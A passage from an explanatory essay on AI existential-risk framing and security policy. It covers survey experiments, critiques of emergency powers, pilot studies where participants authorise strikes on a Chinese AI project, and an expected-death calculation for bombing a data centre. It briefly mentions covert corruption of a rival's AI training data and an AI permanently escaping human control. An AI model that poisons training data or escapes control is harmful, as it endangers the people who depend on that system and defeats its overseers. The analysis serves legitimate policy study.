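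In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Three groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a possible catastrophe, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same for each group. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

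The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capacity to cause present harms also rose slightly. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests distraction, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the difference. Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than the existential ones.

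This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about biased software. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry about both, while a parliament with limited time for AI or an agency with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same point, that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

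The argument about distraction also has weak steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies one of its steps as the claim that talk of extinction has drawn hype and investment to AI. A simpler explanation is that the release of ChatGPT brought in the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, supports taking extreme risks seriously. The principle in its title, a low bar for big dangers, is reasonable for deciding what to discuss, because discussion does little harm, but it is a much less reliable guide to deciding whether to bomb.

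Besides distraction, Elkana worried about how many options people consider and what happens to dissenters. Researchers could test the effect on options by showing people the same headlines and then asking them to compare several policies, including the drawbacks of each. Hoes and Gilardi's published results cover how worried people were, not how many options they considered.

### Emergency powers and the price of dissent

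In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued most directly that studying existential risk could lead to dangerous policies. Both worked at university institutes devoted to the subject. They objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach, in which the greatest loss from extinction is an immense future population of technologically enhanced beings. They quoted Bostrom's calculation that even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing that future is worth more than a billion human lives.

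In the threshold formula, this makes L so large that almost any drawback of acting seems negligible. Cremer and Kemp conclude that a government could use such reasoning to excuse nearly anything, whatever the philosophers intended. They cite Bostrom's argument for using force against countries that develop dangerous nanotechnology without controls, and a later paper in which he considered constant surveillance of everyone on Earth.

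Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of seizing emergency powers in a crisis. Forty-five days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which expanded detention and surveillance. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where executives had more emergency provisions and used them, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. The causation may partly run the other way, since governments turn to emergency powers when things are going badly.

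Their best example is nuclear weapons, because these are an existential threat to which governments have responded. The United States gave the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack and built an elaborate system of secrecy. Something similar happened in Israel, where secrecy limited debate more than Holocaust language did.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies, surveys and a more varied group of researchers to have a say in which risks humanity takes. They expect voters to reject measures that might kill a large share of them. Israeli polls from 2012 give this view some support, since most people feared an Iranian bomb and still opposed Israel attacking alone. But voters probably wouldn't know about a covert operation to corrupt a rival's AI training data, so they couldn't restrain it.

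*Technocracy vs populism*, a reply on a forum for effective altruists, argues that more populist decisions are worse on average. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and the movement's donors fund much of the research on existential risk. In Israel, neither experts nor the public were consistently more cautious. Politicians overruled the intelligence chiefs who opposed the Osirak raid. In 2025, the security services and most Jewish Israelis supported attacking Iran.

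The paper's reception is some evidence of what people risk by dissenting. In a post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over it. She said people had argued about whether they should publish it and whether donors would stop funding them and their institutions. This is one side's account, and criticising the main donors would be awkward in any small field. Still, Elkana's complaint would lead one to expect this kind of pressure among people who believe that everyone's survival depends on their work.

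Cremer and Kemp are open to stopping dangerous technology, and they complain that writers on existential risk dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly. Someone could share all their fears about emergency powers and still want a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, provided that governments agreed to it democratically and did not enforce it with bombs.

### Would people support attacking an AI project?

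No large survey experiment appears to have tested whether calling AI an existential threat makes people more willing to attack or sabotage a foreign AI project. Two tiny pilot studies come closest.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a study of 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk. About half read a scenario in which they were president of the United States, a Chinese AI system had begun rapidly improving itself, and China would soon give it control of its armed forces. In the scenario, advisers called this "a plausible existential threat to national security" and unanimously recommended an immediate strike with all available capabilities. About eight people, or 38 percent of those who read the scenario, authorised the strike.

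Everyone who faced that decision read the words "existential threat", so the pilot cannot show whether they mattered. The unanimous advice, or the statement that no better intelligence would arrive in time, may have had more influence. Readers of the scenario also thought cooperation between the two countries was somewhat more likely. On average, they gave a 19 percent chance of a mutual pause in AI development at some point in the next century, compared with 13 percent in the control group.

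*Mikko's Shortform* describes a similar scenario tested on 40 people in the United States. This time it did not noticeably change attitudes to cooperation. Ninety percent of conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20 percent of liberals. Each percentage is probably based on only about ten people, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. Both groups strongly agreed that no country should have sole control of superintelligent AI. Apparently, people can want an international project to develop it and still be willing to bomb a rival that seems about to build it first.

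Most sabotage would be less dramatic than this. Sukin, a political scientist at Oxford, asked Americans about hypothetical military strikes whose weapons, civilian casualties and chances of success varied at random. Expected casualties influenced people most, but they also preferred cyberattacks to every other kind of strike, even when the other features were the same. The study wasn't about AI, but it suggests that if fear of superintelligence makes people more willing to support force, support will probably rise first for cyberattacks on data centres, which seem clean and leave no bomb damage.

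A rival's behaviour may matter more than the technology. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, 2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinion shifted when people were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. The question concerned keeping up with a rival rather than attacking one.

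A proper experiment would describe the same Chinese AI project to all participants, tell some that it is an existential threat and others that it is a serious danger, and vary the stated probability of catastrophe. It should also mention China's nuclear weapons to half the participants. Ideally, some of them would be officials. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, reports on a survey of policymakers, military planners and technical experts about advanced AI, which shows that researchers can reach such people.

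### Sears and the danger of doing too little

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, thought governments usually make the opposite mistake. In his doctoral dissertation, he asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to all humanity. He called this "macrosecuritization failure". Macrosecuritization is the attempt to have such a danger treated as a matter of survival above the level of any one state. The forum post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints his summary.

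No world body has the authority to declare an emergency for humanity and act on it, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders hear one account in which humanity is in danger, which gives rivals a reason to cooperate, and a competing account in which a rival endangers the nation. Sears thought leaders tend to accept the second account, and fear the rival more than the shared catastrophe, when the balance of power is unstable, when influential people at home promote that account, and when the leaders already see threats in national terms.

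He studied attempts to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. The atomic case fits his argument well, since the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree and built enormous arsenals. The convention fits it less well, because the powers agreed to ban biological weapons, although the Soviet Union kept making them in secret.

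Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, go further and find that no attempt to do this for nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. That finding depends on a strict standard for success. Governments have banned most nuclear tests and cut their arsenals by treaty, and whether those steps count as extraordinary is open to dispute. Scholars disagree about the same question in ordinary securitization.

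The public may also be hard to mobilise. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation over AI. They think people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see their own place in the story. They conclude that people worry more about jobs, relationships and mental health, and support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. Netanyahu did not have this difficulty with Iran, because most Israelis already believed him about the danger.

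Sears's thesis fits quite well with the fear that talk of survival leads to reckless force, though the two seem to conflict. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest with China has a reason both to neglect the dangers of its own systems and to sabotage Chinese ones. It would then act too aggressively against China while doing too little about the danger they share. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) warned that treating such threats as matters of national security could make them worse, and proposed a policy to protect humankind instead.

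Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that this would be safer. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and they fear that a powerful state would do so while pursuing "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Their objection applies to the draft treaty against superintelligence, under which the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that reviews attacks. But the objection doesn't solve Sears's problem, because great powers that refuse to act for humanity can also destroy humanity.

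### How the conditions differ

| Condition | Iraq and Iran | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declared hostility | Leaders called for Israel's destruction | An uncontrolled system might give no warning |
| Remembered catastrophe | The Holocaust | None caused by AI |
| Source of the danger | A foreign state | Any advanced developer, including one's own |
| Target | Reactors and enrichment plants | Data centres, and files that people can copy |
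| Possible retaliation | Missiles and allied armed groups | Nuclear weapons, if the target is in China |

Begin's rule of believing an enemy's threats gives no guidance about an AI system that has made no threats and whose developers mean no harm. The framing should therefore be less persuasive for AI, unless a leader presents a rival government, rather than the AI itself, as the threat.

US officials have described AI both as a threat and as a risk. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examined 25 documents and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. In some government texts, officials described threats, named adversaries and called for urgent, exceptional measures. In others, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, they described risks and proposed monitoring and regulation. Technical organisations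 tended to describe a danger to all humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 1,135 passages under "risk" and 383 under "threat", which suggests that the calmer language was more common. These counts don't measure how persuasive either kind of language was, and one presidential speech may have more influence than many passages in agency reports.

The lack of a remembered catastrophe also weakens the framing. People who warn about AI have to compare it to the Conquistadors or nuclear war, and few listeners lost family to either. That could change quickly if an AI disaster killed thousands of people, even if it had little to do with superintelligence. The Hamas attack of 2023 made Israelis much less willing to rely on warning time, and such a disaster might do the same elsewhere. For now, the claimed loss is larger than in any Israeli case, but the evidence for its probability is thinner because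 there is no record against which to check a forecast of extinction.

Israel could stop Iraq's reactor without shutting down an Israeli company. A government that takes the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously must restrain its own developers, who have money, lawyers and a good reason to question the evidence. Their opposition should keep the debate about the danger open. Domestic projects also limit what an attack abroad can achieve, even if nobody has copied the targeted system's weights to another site. If three projects are equally dangerous and only one is foreign, destroying that one removes at most a third of the risk, and less if the other two then speed up.

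Fear of nuclear retaliation ought to make leaders much more careful than Begin had to be. But if they attack anyway and are wrong, the result could be far worse than the deaths at Osirak and a covert Iraqi program. Suppose a strike on a Chinese data centre has a 20 percent chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, for an expected toll of 200 million deaths. If the strike would remove a third of the risk that AI kills all eight billion people, that risk would have to exceed 7.5 percent for the strike to save more lives than it took, in expectation.

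That threshold is 75 times the one in the earlier example of a raid that halves the risk of a nuclear attack on 4 million people. Some AI researchers would say the danger exceeds even the higher threshold, so for them the arithmetic does not rule out a strike. But they would also have to be confident that governments fighting a nuclear war would not rush to build the most powerful AI they could, since this might increase the danger the strike was meant to reduce.

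The calculation changes if the fear is Chinese domination rather than extinction. If losing the race would lead to, say, 50 million deaths, even certainty of losing would not justify a strike expected to kill 200 million. One can reply that subjection is bad in ways that deaths do not measure, as many people thought during the Cold War. Even so, a strike that might be defensible to prevent extinction would be very hard to defend as a way to stay ahead, and a president could easily cite the risk of extinction while acting to stay ahead.

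### Resilience and its limits

A government that doubts both the forecasts and whether bombing would work can try to make society harder to harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast its effects arrive. They see alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one of several defences. They consider resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected defence and write that it "must become central".

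In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain what this means in practice. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get AI-assisted security testing, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders better. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI, and they don't require a government to predict which AI system will be dangerous.

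Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it:

- restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened;
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- bypasses the normal process of government.

They think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has. A secret attack on a foreign data centre would have the first and last, and would probably also kill or injure technicians and neighbours. Their rule conflicts with the threshold formula, in which a larger possible loss lowers the threshold for acting. The rule is a useful correction because the people who estimate the loss often want to act.

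They also doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI from spreading. The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was helped by the fact that bombs need enriched uranium. The main AI techniques are public, and capable adversaries catch up within months. A government that relied only on denying others the technology would have to keep extending its controls.

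The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what Kapoor and Narayanan say about AI's slow effect on jobs but not their view of its dangers. As they describe his argument, AI develops abilities that surprise even its makers, and this justifies extraordinary rules, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. His objection is strongest where recovery is impossible. Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security, where worms did billions of dollars of damage and engineers then built better defences. People could learn from those attacks because they survived them. They would not get another attempt if an AI system permanently escaped human control, and the defences Kapoor and Narayanan describe are mostly against people who misuse AI.

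Kapoor and his colleagues think there is still time, partly because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. That result is evidence only about the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. If later agents pass, the case for exceptional measures will be stronger.

Such measures need not involve an attack. A government could require a licence for the largest training runs, or order its own companies to stop them. It would risk losing income and its lead in AI, but it would not risk a nuclear war. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who wants extraordinary powers to say in advance where they would stop. They have in mind limits on publishing and selling AI, but the question is more pressing for people who would also bomb a data centre.
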